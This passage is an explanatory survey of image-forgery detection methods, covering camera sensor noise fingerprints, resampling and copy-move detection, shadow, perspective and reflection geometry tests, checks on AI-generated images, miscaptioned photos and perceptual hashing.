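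Random noise hides such small errors in a single picture, so analysts need many pictures from the same camera. Software filters the noise out of each one and subtracts the filtered version from the original, leaving a residual that is mostly noise. Averaging the residuals cancels the random part and keeps the constant part. If random noise typically shifts a pixel by 5 brightness levels, averaging 300 pictures reduces the shift to about 0.3, and a constant error of 1 becomes visible.

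Bright pictures contain more of the pattern, so the usual formula gives them more weight:

pattern = sum of (residual × picture) ÷ sum of (picture × picture)

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 in one picture and 200 in another, with residuals of 2 and 1. The estimate is (200 + 200) ÷ (10,000 + 40,000), or 0.008.

In *Detecting Digital Image Forgeries Using Sensor Pattern Noise*, Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan (2006) averaged 300 pictures per camera and recommended using more than 50. According to Kirchner, a handful is usually enough if they show an evenly lit surface. Software then subtracts the average of each row and column, because demosaicing and the sensor's circuits leave traces that many cameras share.

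### Matching a picture to a camera

To test a questioned picture, software extracts its residual and measures how strongly it correlates with the camera's fingerprint. It does this at the correct alignment and at every other possible shift, and compares the results in a score called peak-to-correlation energy (PCE):

PCE = (correlation at the peak)² ÷ average of (correlation at other shifts)²

Most analysts declare a match when the score exceeds 60, meaning the peak is nearly eight times the typical correlation elsewhere. The threshold comes from *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Filler, 2009), which tested over a million Flickr pictures from 6,896 cameras of 150 models. At that threshold, the test linked 97.62 percent of pictures to the right camera and wrongly matched about 2.4 in every 100,000.

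That false-match rate is very low, but it is far higher than chance would produce. If the correlations followed a normal distribution, a score above 60 would occur by chance about once in a hundred trillion comparisons. Real residuals don't follow that distribution exactly, but the gap is so large that most of the false matches probably had a specific cause, such as processing traces that several cameras shared.

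### A missing pattern inside one picture

A pasted region lacks the part of the fingerprint that belongs at its position. Even a region from the same camera, or from elsewhere in the same picture, has the pattern of a different part of the sensor.

Lukáš and colleagues tested this on six forgeries they had made. They correlated each suspicious region with the fingerprint and compared the result with the correlations for 9,000 regions of the same shape that could not contain the right pattern. From these they computed a p-value, the estimated probability that a region without the pattern would correlate at least as strongly. They judged a region forged if its p-value was above 0.001. They also tested each forgery after saving it at JPEG qualities of 100, 90, 80 and 70.

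| Forgery | Source of the pasted object | Resized? | Lowest p-value | Other test expected to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | Same picture | No | 0.60 | Copy-move detection |
| Woodchuck | Same picture | No | 0.026 | Copy-move detection |
| Goat | Another picture, same camera | Slightly | 0.59 | Resampling detection |
| Person | Another camera | Slightly | 0.0048 | Resampling detection |
| Car | Another camera | Slightly | 0.75 | Resampling detection |
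| Head | Another picture, same camera | Slightly | 0.39 | None |

The method caught all six at every quality, although the person came fairly close to passing as genuine. The last column gives the researchers' expectations, which they did not test.

Lukáš and colleagues treat a region as forged unless there is strong evidence that it contains the camera's noise pattern. Only about one forged region in a thousand should pass their test, but they set no limit on how many genuine regions fail. A black coat or an overexposed sky can fail because it contains little of the pattern, and dense foliage can fail because the noise filter leaves some of its texture in the residual. They therefore also tested other regions of similar brightness in the same picture to check that those passed. Later researchers trained software to predict from brightness, texture and flatness how strong the correlation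 should be, and marked a region only if a clear correlation was expected but missing. Kirchner describes the performance of these predictors as rather mixed.

The fingerprint is hard to detect in small regions because random variation in a correlation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pixels. If the true correlation is 0.03, it is about 100 times the random variation across a picture of 12 million pixels, but only about twice the random variation in a window of 64 by 64 pixels, a common choice for localization. Many untouched windows will therefore appear to lack the fingerprint, so software has to combine evidence from neighbouring windows.

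The analyst also needs the camera, or other pictures known to come from it. Kirchner recommends the method only when there is strong reason to believe a particular camera took the picture. If the edited region is small, a match across the whole frame can provide that reason.

### Whether the pattern is unique

Investigators have relied on sensor fingerprints in court, on the premise that two cameras never match. Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*, tested that premise on more than 33,000 Flickr pictures from 45 smartphone models and 25 other camera models. They compared each user's fingerprint with pictures that other people had taken with the same model. At the usual threshold of 60, the rate of false matches varied enormously:

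| Model | False matches |
|---|---|
| iPhone 11 Pro Max | 0% |
| iPhone 11 Pro | 8.5% |
| Samsung Galaxy S10 (12 megapixels) | 18.1% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro (20 megapixels) | 27.4% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro (40 megapixels) | 0% |
| Fujifilm X-T30 | 99.2% |

Cameras of the same model are the hardest to tell apart, and the test included only a few users of some models (five for the X-T30). Even so, the result is hard to dismiss. Fujifilm writes the serial number into the metadata, which confirmed that the X-T30 pictures came from different cameras. Raising the threshold does not help, because many false matches scored well above the typical true match. One of the researchers worked for Amped Software, which sells a program that uses this technique, so the finding went against the company's commercial interest.

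Software is usually the cause of false matches. Most of those on the iPhone 11 Pro involved portrait mode, which blurs the background artificially. Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez (2025) showed in *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* that iPhones add a characteristic noise pattern to the blurred areas. Leaving those areas out of the comparison greatly reduced the false matches. Software can also add a common pattern to pictures from larger cameras after they leave the camera. *The Adobe Hidden Feature and its Impact on Sensor Attribution* (Butora and Bas, 2024) traces many false matches to Adobe software that converts raw files.

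On some Samsung phones, the common pattern is stronger than the fingerprint. Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río (2025), in *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images*, found that the international versions of the Galaxy S9, S9+, S10 and S10+ put the same diagonal pattern into ordinary photos, so the usual test could not tell one phone from another. The cheaper Galaxy A53 to A56, the last released in 2025, have similar patterns.

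The researchers recovered the real fingerprint of an S10 by taking reference pictures in its professional mode, which saves raw sensor data. At a threshold of 60, it matched 94 percent of the test pictures from the same sensor and none from other sensors. But the analyst needs the phone to take the reference pictures, and the cheaper models cannot save raw data.

In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for the common pattern without raw files. They collected 1,200 pictures from 30 phones (Google Pixel 10 Pro and Pro XL, Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra and iPhone 17 Pro Max) and compared phones only within groups that shared a model and software version. To keep false matches to 5 percent, they had to raise the threshold from 60 to between 213 and 2,652, depending on the group.

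They correct for this by subtracting the average score that the same picture gets against the other phones in the group. Suppose a picture scores 1,600 against a suspect's phone, and 1,490, 1,500 and 1,510 against three others. Most of the 1,600 comes from the pattern the phones share, although the score looks overwhelming on its own. Subtracting the average of 1,500 leaves 100, which measures what is specific to the suspect's phone.

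| Phones (software version) | Correct matches, usual score | Correct matches, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro Max (iOS 26.1) | 11.2% | 93.8% |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra (BYLR) | 30.0% | 44.0% |

All these figures allow 5 percent false matches, which Loison and colleagues consider far too many for casework. No group had more than six phones, and the method assumes that one of the candidates took the picture. Including that phone also raises the average subtracted from the other phones' scores, which makes them easier to rule out than if police had seized only the wrong phones. The experiment is still good evidence that an individual fingerprint survives in the newest phones, but developing a reliable test will require many more phones of each model.

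### Whether only editing removes it

The fingerprint survives ordinary JPEG compression well, as the tests down to quality 70 showed, but it has to line up with the picture pixel by pixel. Cropping is easy to handle because the software already tries every shift. If somebody has resized the picture, the software must also search for the right scale. Lens distortion correction is harder to handle because it bends the picture by different amounts at different zoom settings.

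Phones that merge several exposures cause a similar problem within a single photo. In one merged Samsung photo, Vázquez-Padín and colleagues used the diagonal pattern to measure how far each part had moved. The top left corner had shifted by (5, 3) pixels and the bottom left corner by (5, −3). No single alignment fits both corners, so a genuine photo can appear to come from a different camera.

Samsung's portrait mode can make an untouched photo look like a composite. When the Vigo researchers mapped a portrait block by block, the blurred background did not correlate with the sensor's fingerprint, whereas the version saved before blurring correlated evenly across the frame. An analyst who did not know about the blur could conclude that somebody had replaced the background. On iPhones, the same kind of blur instead causes false matches between different phones. Analysts need to know how each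 phone model processes its pictures before they interpret a match or a gap in the fingerprint. Gaps also can't show where an image was edited if it has been fully regenerated, because regeneration replaces the sensor's noise everywhere.

### Traces of resizing and rotation

People who paste an object into a photo often have to enlarge or rotate it, so the software calculates new pixels from the old ones. Nearly doubling the width of a row with the values 10, 20 and 40 gives 10, 15, 20, 30, 40. Every second value is now the average of its two neighbours, which rarely happens so regularly in a photograph. Rotation and other enlargements mix neighbouring pixels in varying proportions, but the proportions often repeat at regular intervals too.

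An analyst does not normally know the scale or angle, so the software looks for the rule that best predicts each pixel from its neighbours and maps how well the rule fits. In the doubled row, the map alternates between good and poor fits. This regular alternation is the evidence of resampling, since a good fit alone could come from a smooth sky, where the rule fits well everywhere. Halving a picture by keeping every second pixel leaves no such trace, because it creates no new dependence between pixels. Pasting an object at its original size also leaves none, because the object is not resampled.

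Demosaicing also calculates pixels from their neighbours, so camera-original pictures contain a regular pattern that a pasted region can interrupt. Ordinary processing such as resizing for a website, digital zoom and lens correction resamples the entire picture. As with double compression, the useful evidence is a region that differs from the rest. JPEG compression weakens this evidence by rounding away the exact relationships between pixels, and its 8-pixel grid adds another regular pattern.

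### Copied regions

*Forensic Media Analysis* (Grigoras and Smith, 2016) lists copying one part of a photo over another among the most common manipulations in research papers. Some people then adjust the patch's brightness and contrast to disguise it. Copy-move detection searches the picture for two regions that are too similar to be a coincidence.

Comparing every block with every other would take too long. The duck photo measures 1,712 by 2,288 pixels, and with a block starting at almost every pixel there are nearly 4 million blocks and about 7.7 trillion pairs. Software instead reduces each block to a short list of numbers, often its coarse frequency values, which compression changes least. It sorts the lists so that similar blocks are next to each other, then compares only neighbours. If hundreds of matching pairs have the same displacement, say 300 pixels to the right and 40 down, the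 software marks both regions.

Repetition in a scene can produce false matches in a search for copied regions. Two patches of clear sky are nearly identical, as are windows in a modern office block or printed letters in a document. In a high-quality file, noise can distinguish a copy from real repetition, because two real windows have different random noise while a copied window has the same noise as its source. Heavy compression removes this difference. Resizing or retouching a copy makes it harder to find, and the search cannot find an object pasted from another picture.

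Copy-move detection does not show which of two matching regions is the copy. If the analyst has the camera's sensor fingerprint, it can identify the original, because only the original region matches the fingerprint at its position.

### Krawetz's wavelet method

Krawetz proposed using wavelets to find resized objects in pictures that had been resaved so often that ELA no longer showed anything. Wavelets are short wave shapes of different sizes and positions that can be added together to rebuild a picture. Rebuilding a picture of 800 by 600 pixels exactly takes up to 480,000 of them per colour channel. With only 1 percent of them the picture is blurry, and it sharpens as the software adds more. Krawetz reasoned that an unedited picture should sharpen everywhere at about the same rate.

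To demonstrate this, he placed three copies of a toy dinosaur in one picture at different sizes. The shrunken one was sharp with 3 percent of the wavelets, the original-size one with 5 percent and the enlarged one with 8 percent. In a composite from an image-manipulation contest, which put Hillary Clinton's head on another body, the torso was sharp with 5 percent while the face was still blurry.

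The false result came from Brian Walski's Basra composite. The face of a man in a plaid shirt was sharp with about 2 percent of the wavelets, while the faces of a man behind him and a child in front of him were still blurry with 8 percent. This suggested that the three belonged to separate layers, and the full wavelet analysis suggested up to nine layers among the people. But Krawetz had the two source photographs, and neither showed anything irregular about the man in the plaid shirt. When Krawetz combined them himself, that man's face again sharpened early.

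Krawetz attributed the effect to the shirt's regular pattern, which happened to suit the wavelets. Cynthia Baron suggested rotating the picture before the analysis as a check, since the software processes one direction before the other. After rotation the shirt was no longer unusually sharp, but the face kept some of its sharpness, so the check is useful but incomplete.

Krawetz discovered the mistake only because he had the source photographs, which analysts usually lack. A more common innocent cause of an uneven result is an out-of-focus background, which sharpens at a different rate from a sharp subject. Krawetz published no separate error rate for the wavelet method, so an uneven result is at most a reason to run other tests.

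### Learned noise maps

Researchers now train neural networks to extract traces that older methods isolate with hand-built filters. The best-known example is Noiseprint, which Davide Cozzolino and Luisa Verdoliva introduced as a fingerprint of a camera model. They trained a network on pairs of small patches to produce similar noise maps when both patches came from the same camera model and the same position in the frame, and different maps otherwise. The maps suppress the scene and keep the marks of the camera's processing, so an object pasted from a photo taken with another model can stand out as a patch with a different texture.

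Noiseprint keeps the traces that phones of the same model share, which analysts try to remove when they want to identify one phone. It therefore needs no reference pictures from the camera, so it is practical for pictures of unknown origin. But it cannot identify an individual camera, and it may miss an object copied from another picture taken with the same phone model. Phone processing that varies within the frame, such as artificial blur, could also look like a splice. Kirchner cites early evidence that combining model traces with a sensor fingerprint helps most on small pictures. TruFor uses the same kind of learned noise pattern as Noiseprint.

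Other networks improve sensor fingerprinting. Kirchner and Cameron Johnson trained one to extract the pattern from a single picture, and it separated cameras better than the standard noise filter on patches as small as 50 by 50 pixels. It must be retrained for each camera. Another network replaces the correlation step, needs no such retraining, and reportedly far outperformed the PCE score. As of Kirchner's review, nobody had tested either network on pictures whose pixels no longer lined up with the sensor, as is normal in photos that a phone has merged from several frames.

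## Shadows, reflections and perspective

Most of the traces described so far are tiny differences between pixels, which resizing and compression degrade. But a scene's layout, such as the position of a lamppost relative to its shadow, stays the same when a website shrinks a photo and saves it at low quality, so analysts can test even a poor copy for physical impossibilities. Kee, O'Brien and Farid (2013), in *Exposing Photo Manipulation with Inconsistent Shadows*, name this as an advantage of their shadow test. Perspective, shadow and reflection tests all rely on straight lines that must meet at one point.

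### Vanishing points

Railway tracks seem to converge in the distance. Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, explains why. If a point lies X metres to the side of the camera, Y metres above it and Z metres in front of it, a camera with focal length f records it at:

horizontal position = f × X ÷ Z

vertical position = f × Y ÷ Z

If railway rails are 1.4 metres apart and the focal length *f* is 1,000 pixels, the rails appear 200 pixels apart in the picture at a distance of 7 metres, 20 pixels apart at 70 metres, and 2 pixels apart at 700 metres. A line that runs *a* metres sideways and *b* metres upwards for every *c* metres away from the camera approaches the position (*f* × *a* ÷ *c*, *f* × *b* ÷ *c*) in the picture. This position does not depend on where the line starts, so all lines with the same direction approach the same vanishing point. Parallel lines that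 are also parallel to the sensor have no vanishing point and stay parallel in the picture.

If a kitchen counter lines up with the floor tiles, its edges must share the tiles' vanishing points, even though the counter is higher. If the counter stands at an angle to the tiles, its edges have different vanishing points, but these must still lie on the straight line through the tiles' vanishing points, because the counter top and the floor are parallel.

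Any two lines that are not parallel cross somewhere, so an analyst needs at least three to test whether they meet at one point. Even in a genuine photo they seldom meet exactly, because people mark the edges by hand and lenses bend straight lines slightly. Farid calculates the point closest to all the lines. He attributes small misses to marking errors or the lens and large ones to a probable inconsistency, but he sets no boundary between the two. The analyst also has to be sure that the edges are parallel in the real scene, and in an old house they may not be.

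### Tracing a shadow back to its light

A point on the edge of a shadow, the point on the object that cast it, and the light source lie on one straight line. A lens without distortion records straight lines as straight, so the three also line up in the picture. Farid (2015), in *Photo Forensics*, describes a test based on this:

1. Choose a distinct point on a shadow, such as the tip of a lamppost's shadow.
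2. Find the matching point on the object, here the top of the lamppost.
3. Draw a line through both points and extend it beyond the edge of the picture.
4. Do the same for other objects until at least three lines show where the light is.
5. Draw lines for the suspicious object and check whether they pass through the same point.

In this invented example, the picture is 1,000 pixels wide and 500 high, and the positions count from its lower left corner:

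| Object | Shadow point | Matching point on the object | Where the line reaches a height of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamppost | (100, 100) | (200, 300) | 400 |
| Tree | (300, 50) | (340, 310) | 400 |
| Road sign | (600, 100) | (550, 250) | 400 |
| Pasted person | (900, 100) | (850, 200) | 600 |

The first three lines meet at (400, 700), above the frame, which is where the sun would appear if the picture were taller. The pasted person's line misses that point by about 180 pixels.

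The rule holds for a desk lamp as well as the sun, and for shadows on any surface, including a shadow that falls partly on the road and partly on a wall. Farid demonstrated it by inserting a car into a photo of a sunny street. The lines from the surrounding scene met at one point, but the car's lines did not pass through it.

Some genuine photos give odd results. When the light is behind the camera, the lines meet in the lower half of the picture plane, as if the sun were underground. Indoors, several lamps may light different parts of a room, so the analyst can compare only objects that clearly share a light.

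A small marking error can move the crossing point a long way when the two lines are almost parallel. If the analyst marks the top of the lamppost 3 pixels too far to the right, its line crosses the road sign's line about 11 pixels from the correct point. If the second object's shadow ended only 30 pixels from the lamppost's, the lines would be almost parallel and the same error would move the crossing by about 150 pixels.

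### Adding a margin for error

Kee and colleagues replaced the single line from a shadow to the light with a wedge. The analyst marks a point in the shadow and a range on the object that certainly includes the matching point, and the light must lie inside the resulting wedge. Shading on the object itself, such as the dark side of a fold in a shirt, shows only which side of a line the light is on. Software then searches for a light position that satisfies all these constraints. If there is none, it looks for a small group of contradictory shadows that the analyst can point to.

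A single constraint rules out few light positions. In the researchers' simulations, a random light position satisfied one constraint 73 percent of the time, five constraints 10 percent of the time and twenty constraints 1 percent of the time. The researchers also simulated about a million composites of objects lit from different directions. With 10 constraints, the directions had to differ by 100 degrees before the software caught 80 percent of the fakes. With 20 constraints, a difference of 35 degrees was enough, and with 50 constraints, 10 degrees was enough.

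The software accepted every genuine scene, but a computer had supplied the constraints, and a person who marks one wrongly could make a genuine photo look fake. In an informal trial, five people with an hour's training all analysed a test picture correctly, taking 30 minutes on average, but one had used a constraint that he later agreed was invalid. The trial was too small to yield an error rate.

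Some edits also go undetected when the wedges are wide. In one test photo, the researchers rotated an apple without changing its shadow, and the photo still passed the test. They acknowledge that an informed forger could use the test to make a fake's shadows consistent.

The test can also refute a false claim about a photo. Conspiracy theorists have argued that the shadows in a famous 1969 photo of the Moon landing are impossible. Kee and colleagues marked 11 constraints in the photo and found that a single light source could satisfy them all. The shadows are therefore possible, although their consistency alone could not prove where the photo was taken.

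### Reflections

A line from any point on an object to its reflection in a flat mirror is perpendicular to the mirror. All such lines are therefore parallel, and in a photograph they converge on one point, as railway tracks do. *Exposing photo manipulation with inconsistent reflections* introduced a test for fake reflections based on this geometry. The analyst draws lines between matching points on the object and its reflection, extends them and checks whether they meet at one point. In *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections*, Farid recommends using distinct shapes, such as the corner of a cube or the tip of a cone, because their matching points are easier to identify.

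### Why analysts measure

People are bad at judging shadows and reflections by eye. Farid notes that viewers of a street scene quickly say that the sun is on the right but cannot place it accurately, even though its position can be worked out from the shadows. In *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (2019), Nightingale, Wade and colleagues found that people do not readily use shadows or reflections to decide whether a picture is authentic. An impression that the light looks right or wrong is therefore weak evidence.

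### Krawetz's luminance gradient

Krawetz proposed a way to make lighting visible across a whole picture. For each pixel, software compares the brightness of the eight pixels around it and draws an arrow towards the brightest side, giving the diagonal neighbours less weight because they are farther away. A picture has too many pixels to show every arrow, so the software turns each arrow into a colour. In Krawetz's version, red is strongest for arrows pointing up, green is strongest for arrows pointing left, and blue shows the arrow's length. Where the arrows reverse direction across a face, the colour changes abruptly, at a position that depends on where the light is.

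Krawetz applied the luminance gradient to the altered photo of President Bush's visit to the National Security Agency. ELA had failed to reveal that Admiral Ackbar was added, and so had principal component analysis, a statistical technique that recombines the colour channels to bring out differences between regions. In the luminance gradient map, each person's head had a colour change down the middle, which Krawetz attributed to a light near the middle of the room. Ackbar had no clear change, and his left edge was darker than those of the people. Krawetz concluded that Ackbar was probably added.

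The conclusion was correct, but the map did not prove it. Krawetz conceded that Ackbar's spotty skin could explain the missing colour change. He considered special lighting on Ackbar possible but very unlikely, because the picture showed no focused light. The dark edge is also ambiguous, because the arrow at the outline of a figure depends on both the figure and whatever is behind it, so a different background can change the colour under the same light. Anyone could tell without the map that Ackbar, a fictional alien, had been added to the picture. An analyst who did not already know the answer could have interpreted the same colours differently.

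A 2003 magazine photo of the television chef Rachael Ray was similarly ambiguous. The gradient indicated different light positions for her head, bent arm and legs. Krawetz listed complex lighting, a body assembled from several pictures, and digital manipulation as possible reasons. The photographer later said that the magazine had over-retouched the picture but that it really was her. Straight lines were more informative. The edge of a wall bent near her shoulder, and the wallpaper's grid was wavy between her arm and hip. A lens can also bend lines, but it does so smoothly across the frame, not just in one small area.

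### Measuring light on a known shape

Brightness says more about the light when the analyst knows the shape of the surface. A matt surface is brightest where it faces the light and darkens as it turns away:

brightness = light strength × cosine of the angle to the light + background light

In an image of a sphere, a pixel's position within the circular outline determines which way the surface faces at that point. Farid (2022), in *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, used this to estimate nine numbers that describe the light arriving from all directions. He compared 50 garden spheres generated by OpenAI's DALL-E 2 with 50 photographed ones. The typical lighting was similar, with an R² of 0.80, where 1 means a perfect correlation. The generated spheres had somewhat more light from in front of and behind the camera, and their lighting varied more from picture to picture.

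Farid then generated 10 pictures of gardens with several spheres each and compared the lighting on five spheres in every picture. The R² values were between 0.54 and 0.69, which he took as a sign of inconsistent lighting. He did not photograph real spheres scattered in a garden, so the experiment does not show how much variation shade from plants could cause in a genuine picture.

### Do image generators obey the rules?

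Traditional computer graphics pass the line tests because the software calculates the picture from a 3D model of the scene. AI generators learn from photographs instead, and Farid suspected in 2022 that they would get the geometry wrong. His tests of DALL-E 2 supported this. Two years later, Amped Software tested newer generators. Its *New Research on Shadows and Reflections Presented at WIFS 2024* (2025) reports that the company's researchers made 150 credible-looking pictures with Midjourney, DALL-E and Fooocus, checked them by hand and found that Midjourney did best.

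| Generator | Scene | Pictures | Pictures that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (2022) | Kitchen with a tiled floor | 25 | 0 |
| DALL-E 2 (2022) | Three cubes in sunshine | 25 | 0 |
| DALL-E 2 (2022) | Toy dinosaur and its reflection | 25 | At most 1 |
| Midjourney (2024) | Scenes with shadows | 40 | 24 |
| Midjourney (2024) | Scenes with reflections | 10 | 6 |

DALL-E 2's errors were often hard to see. The lines between its floor tiles met within a few pixels of one point, but the perspective of the counter tops did not match that of the tiles. An analyst who relied on shadows would have found nothing wrong in 60 percent of the Midjourney pictures, although Amped Software, which sells a tool for these tests, presents the Midjourney result as proof that geometry is a powerful check.

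*Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (Sarkar, Mai and colleagues, 2023) automated the comparison with three classifiers. One used detected lines, one the estimated perspective and one the outlines of objects and shadows, all without using the pixels themselves. The AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.97, and the classifiers still worked on pictures that had fooled a pixel-based detector. Trained on pictures from one generator, Kandinsky 3, they also recognised pictures from DALL-E 3, Adobe Firefly and others, but not from DeepFloyd. The scores may partly reflect something other than broken geometry, because many of the real outdoor pictures came from driving datasets and a classifier could have learned the typical viewpoint of a car. The researchers reduced this concern by also testing recent pictures from social media.

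In his April 2025 talk *How To Spot Fake AI Photos*, Farid analysed an AI-generated picture of four captured soldiers. According to PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated 'Photo'*, the picture had no coherent vanishing point and its shadows were impossible. Farid said that AI violates physics because it does not model the world's geometry. *ControlVP* (2025) found that parallel building edges converged on several points instead of one in pictures from DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion 2.1.

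By 2026 that explanation was less convincing. *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (Küchler, Feiden and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six AI editors could realistically switch a lamp on or off, using indoor scenes photographed 1,000 times with the lamp off and on. The researchers divided each edited picture by the original to isolate the lamp's effect, then compared this with the real effect after correcting for overall brightness and colour. An error of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 is as large as the typical variation in the lamp's effect across the picture. They also asked two AI models that interpret images, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, whether the real or the edited picture had more realistic lighting.

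| Editor | Error when switching the lamp on | Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the real photo | GPT-5.5 chose the real photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.81 | 65.7% | 48.6% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.88 | 76.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 1.24 | 65.4% | 73.3% |
| Flux 2 Max | 1.57 | 24.6% | 28.0% |
| Flux 2 Dev | 1.75 | 60.3% | 66.6% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 2.34 | 65.9% | 67.6% |

The errors cover only the best 80 percent of each editor's results. Küchler and colleagues call the best editors remarkably consistent with real physics, though all of them did worse in areas that received less of the lamp's light. Some mistakes were easy to see, such as when Flux 2 Max left the shadows of a staircase in place after switching off the lamp that cast them. However, an analyst with a single questioned picture has no real version to compare it with, and the study measured brightness, not whether shadow lines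 meet at one point.

The ranking also depends on the judge. *PICABench* (2025), which uses AI models to score physical realism, puts GPT Image 1.5 slightly ahead of Nano Banana Pro overall, at 71.3 against 70.3 percent, but GPT Image 1.5 came joint last in the lamp test. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026) gives a further reason not to ask a chatbot whether a shadow is genuine. Of the models it tested, only Gemini 3.1 Pro beat chance at judging whether shadows were physically consistent, and it was still far worse than humans. The study also found that image generators already encode the information about shadows that these models lack.

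Training can also improve a generator's perspective. *iADD* (2026) describes rewarding a generator for correct vanishing points, which raised its score on them without reducing measured image quality. Several pictures of the same scene are harder to fake than one. *Geometric Inconsistency Localization in Multi-View Image Sets* (2026) reports that generators still struggle to keep a scene's geometry the same from different viewpoints, even when each picture looks plausible. Analysts can look for these inconsistencies when they have several photos of an event, but many questioned pictures come alone.

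### Pictures the tests cannot judge

Many photos lack the features these methods measure. An overcast sky leaves no sharp shadows, a portrait against a plain wall has no receding parallel lines, and few scenes contain a flat mirror. Shrinking a photo heavily preserves its geometry but makes matching points harder to locate, so the measurements are less precise.

A small edit inside a real photo is harder to detect. If somebody changes the text on a sign or uses inpainting to remove a knife from a table, the walls, shadows and reflections elsewhere still come from the camera and remain correct. The tests can catch the edit only if it leaves something measurable behind, such as the knife's shadow. Küchler and colleagues observe that the latest editors preserve the unedited parts of a scene almost pixel for pixel, so a picture can keep the original's correct perspective even after a model has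 regenerated all of it.

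## Reused and wrongly captioned photographs

The tests described so far look for signs of editing in a picture or its file, and a misattributed photograph need not contain any. If someone posts an old photo of a flooded street captioned "this morning", its compression, sensor noise, shadows and perspective all pass inspection because nobody has altered them. A clean result can even do harm if people take it as support for the caption.

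Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *AMMeBa*, call reused and wrongly captioned photographs context manipulations and note that the image typically contains no forensic signal. To expose one, somebody has to compare claims about the same picture and work out which came first. Their examples include a post that presented Singapore's Marina Bay Sands resort as a hotel in Nakuru, Kenya, and a photo of fuel prices on a display that was in testing mode. Even with the correct place and date, the fuel-price photo could have misled people.

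In most of the context manipulations they studied, the false caption was text laid over the photo. ELA sometimes picks out added text, but viewers can already see that somebody added the words, and the photo underneath may be untouched.

### How common false captions are

For *AMMeBa*, 83 trained people annotated 135,838 English-language fact checks published up to November 2023. About 80 percent of the recent claims depended on a picture, video or recording. False context was the most common image manipulation throughout the period with enough data, and still made up the majority at the end. Altered and generated pictures were the least common, behind images that simply displayed a written claim. AI-generated pictures were rare until spring 2023 and then multiplied. These shares describe what fact-checkers chose to check, which may differ from what circulates.

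A newer count comes from Community Notes, a scheme on X in which volunteers add context to misleading posts. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, collected 66,135 notes about images, written between January 2021 and January 2026. Using keywords and a language model, they classified 60.2 percent of the images as miscaptioned, 23.3 percent as edited and 16.3 percent as AI-generated. This classification matched the researchers' own labels on 91 to 95 percent of a sample of images. The collection includes notes that other users never rated as helpful, so some of the captions may have been correct.

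AI-generated images are a growing share of these notes. They were also 1.56 times as common among the 1 percent of posts with the most engagement as in the whole collection, while miscaptioned images were 0.91 times as common.

The latest tally suggests that the lead of false context has shrunk. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) covers 3,876 fact-checked claims, with monthly figures from January to May 2026. It counts 1,124 claims that put old or unrelated media in a false context, against 422 about AI-generated images and 206 about manipulated ones. The first figure can include video, however, while the other two cover only images. Adding AI-generated, deepfake and manipulated videos to those two brings their total to 1,123. The site found the claims with search terms that included "deepfake", which probably increased the AI share, and an AI model sorted them.

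The share of AI content in visual misinformation also varies by country. Media@LSE's *Seeing is believing* (2025) describes researchers who set up dummy social media accounts during the 2024 elections in four countries and collected the visual misinformation that appeared in their feeds. Cropped, edited or mislabelled material outnumbered AI content in Belgium, France and the United Kingdom, but not in the United States. EDMO (2026), a European network that monitors disinformation, found AI content in 252 of 1,605 fact-checking articles, or 16 percent, a record at the time. It makes sense to check the caption before analysing the pixels, because false captions are so common and a search takes seconds.

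### How software finds similar pictures

Ordinary hashes, such as MD5 and SHA1, change whenever a file's bytes change, so they can find only exact copies. A perceptual hash is computed from the picture's appearance, so pictures that look alike get similar codes.

Neal Krawetz popularized a simple one, the difference hash or dHash. Software shrinks the picture to a grid 9 values wide and 8 high, converts it to grey, and compares each value with its neighbour on the right. It writes 1 if the right-hand value is brighter and 0 if not. Here is one invented row:

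| | Nine brightness values | Eight bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40, 55, 50, 90, 95, 120, 118, 140, 160 | 10111011 |
| Brightened by 30 | 70, 85, 80, 120, 125, 150, 148, 170, 190 | 10111011 |

Brightening usually leaves the bits unchanged because it adds the same amount to both sides of every comparison. Extreme brightening can change them because values cannot exceed 255. Adding 130 would raise the last two values to that maximum, making them equal and changing the final 1 to 0.

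Eight rows of eight bits make a 64-bit code, and software compares two codes by counting the bits that differ. If resaving the picture changes the 118 to 121, the sixth bit becomes 1 and the row differs from the original in one bit. By a common rule of thumb, codes that differ in up to 5 bits probably come from the same picture, and codes that differ in more than 10 probably come from different ones.

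Two random 64-bit codes would differ in 10 bits or fewer about once in a hundred million comparisons, so a search through a billion pictures would return about ten false matches. Real pictures could produce more, because flat areas such as plain backgrounds tend to give rows of zeros. Longer codes make accidental matches rarer. Hoyt uses a 128-bit version in *Duplicate image detection with perceptual hashing in Python* to keep duplicates out of a photo collection.

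Small edits barely change an image's dHash, since each brightness value influences at most two bits. An analyst can therefore use a dHash to find the original photo used in a composite, but not to show that the two differ. Heavy editing, such as adding a large banner of text, changes many values and can prevent a match.

Even a small crop can change the code enough to prevent a match. If somebody cuts off the first of the nine columns and the software stretches the rest to fill the grid, the row becomes 01111111, which differs from the original in three bits. If every row changed as much, the codes would differ in 24 of 64 bits and the software would find no match. Mirroring the row gives 00100010, which differs from the original in four of its eight bits, as many as two unrelated rows do on average. DomainTools, a security company, advises investigators to flip a suspect picture and search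 again.

Public search engines can use more elaborate methods. According to FotoForensics, other algorithms use colours, edges, corners or frequency patterns, and generally tolerate minor cropping and rotation. The site calls the search engine TinEye exceptional at partial matches, which helps when someone has pasted part of a photo into another picture.

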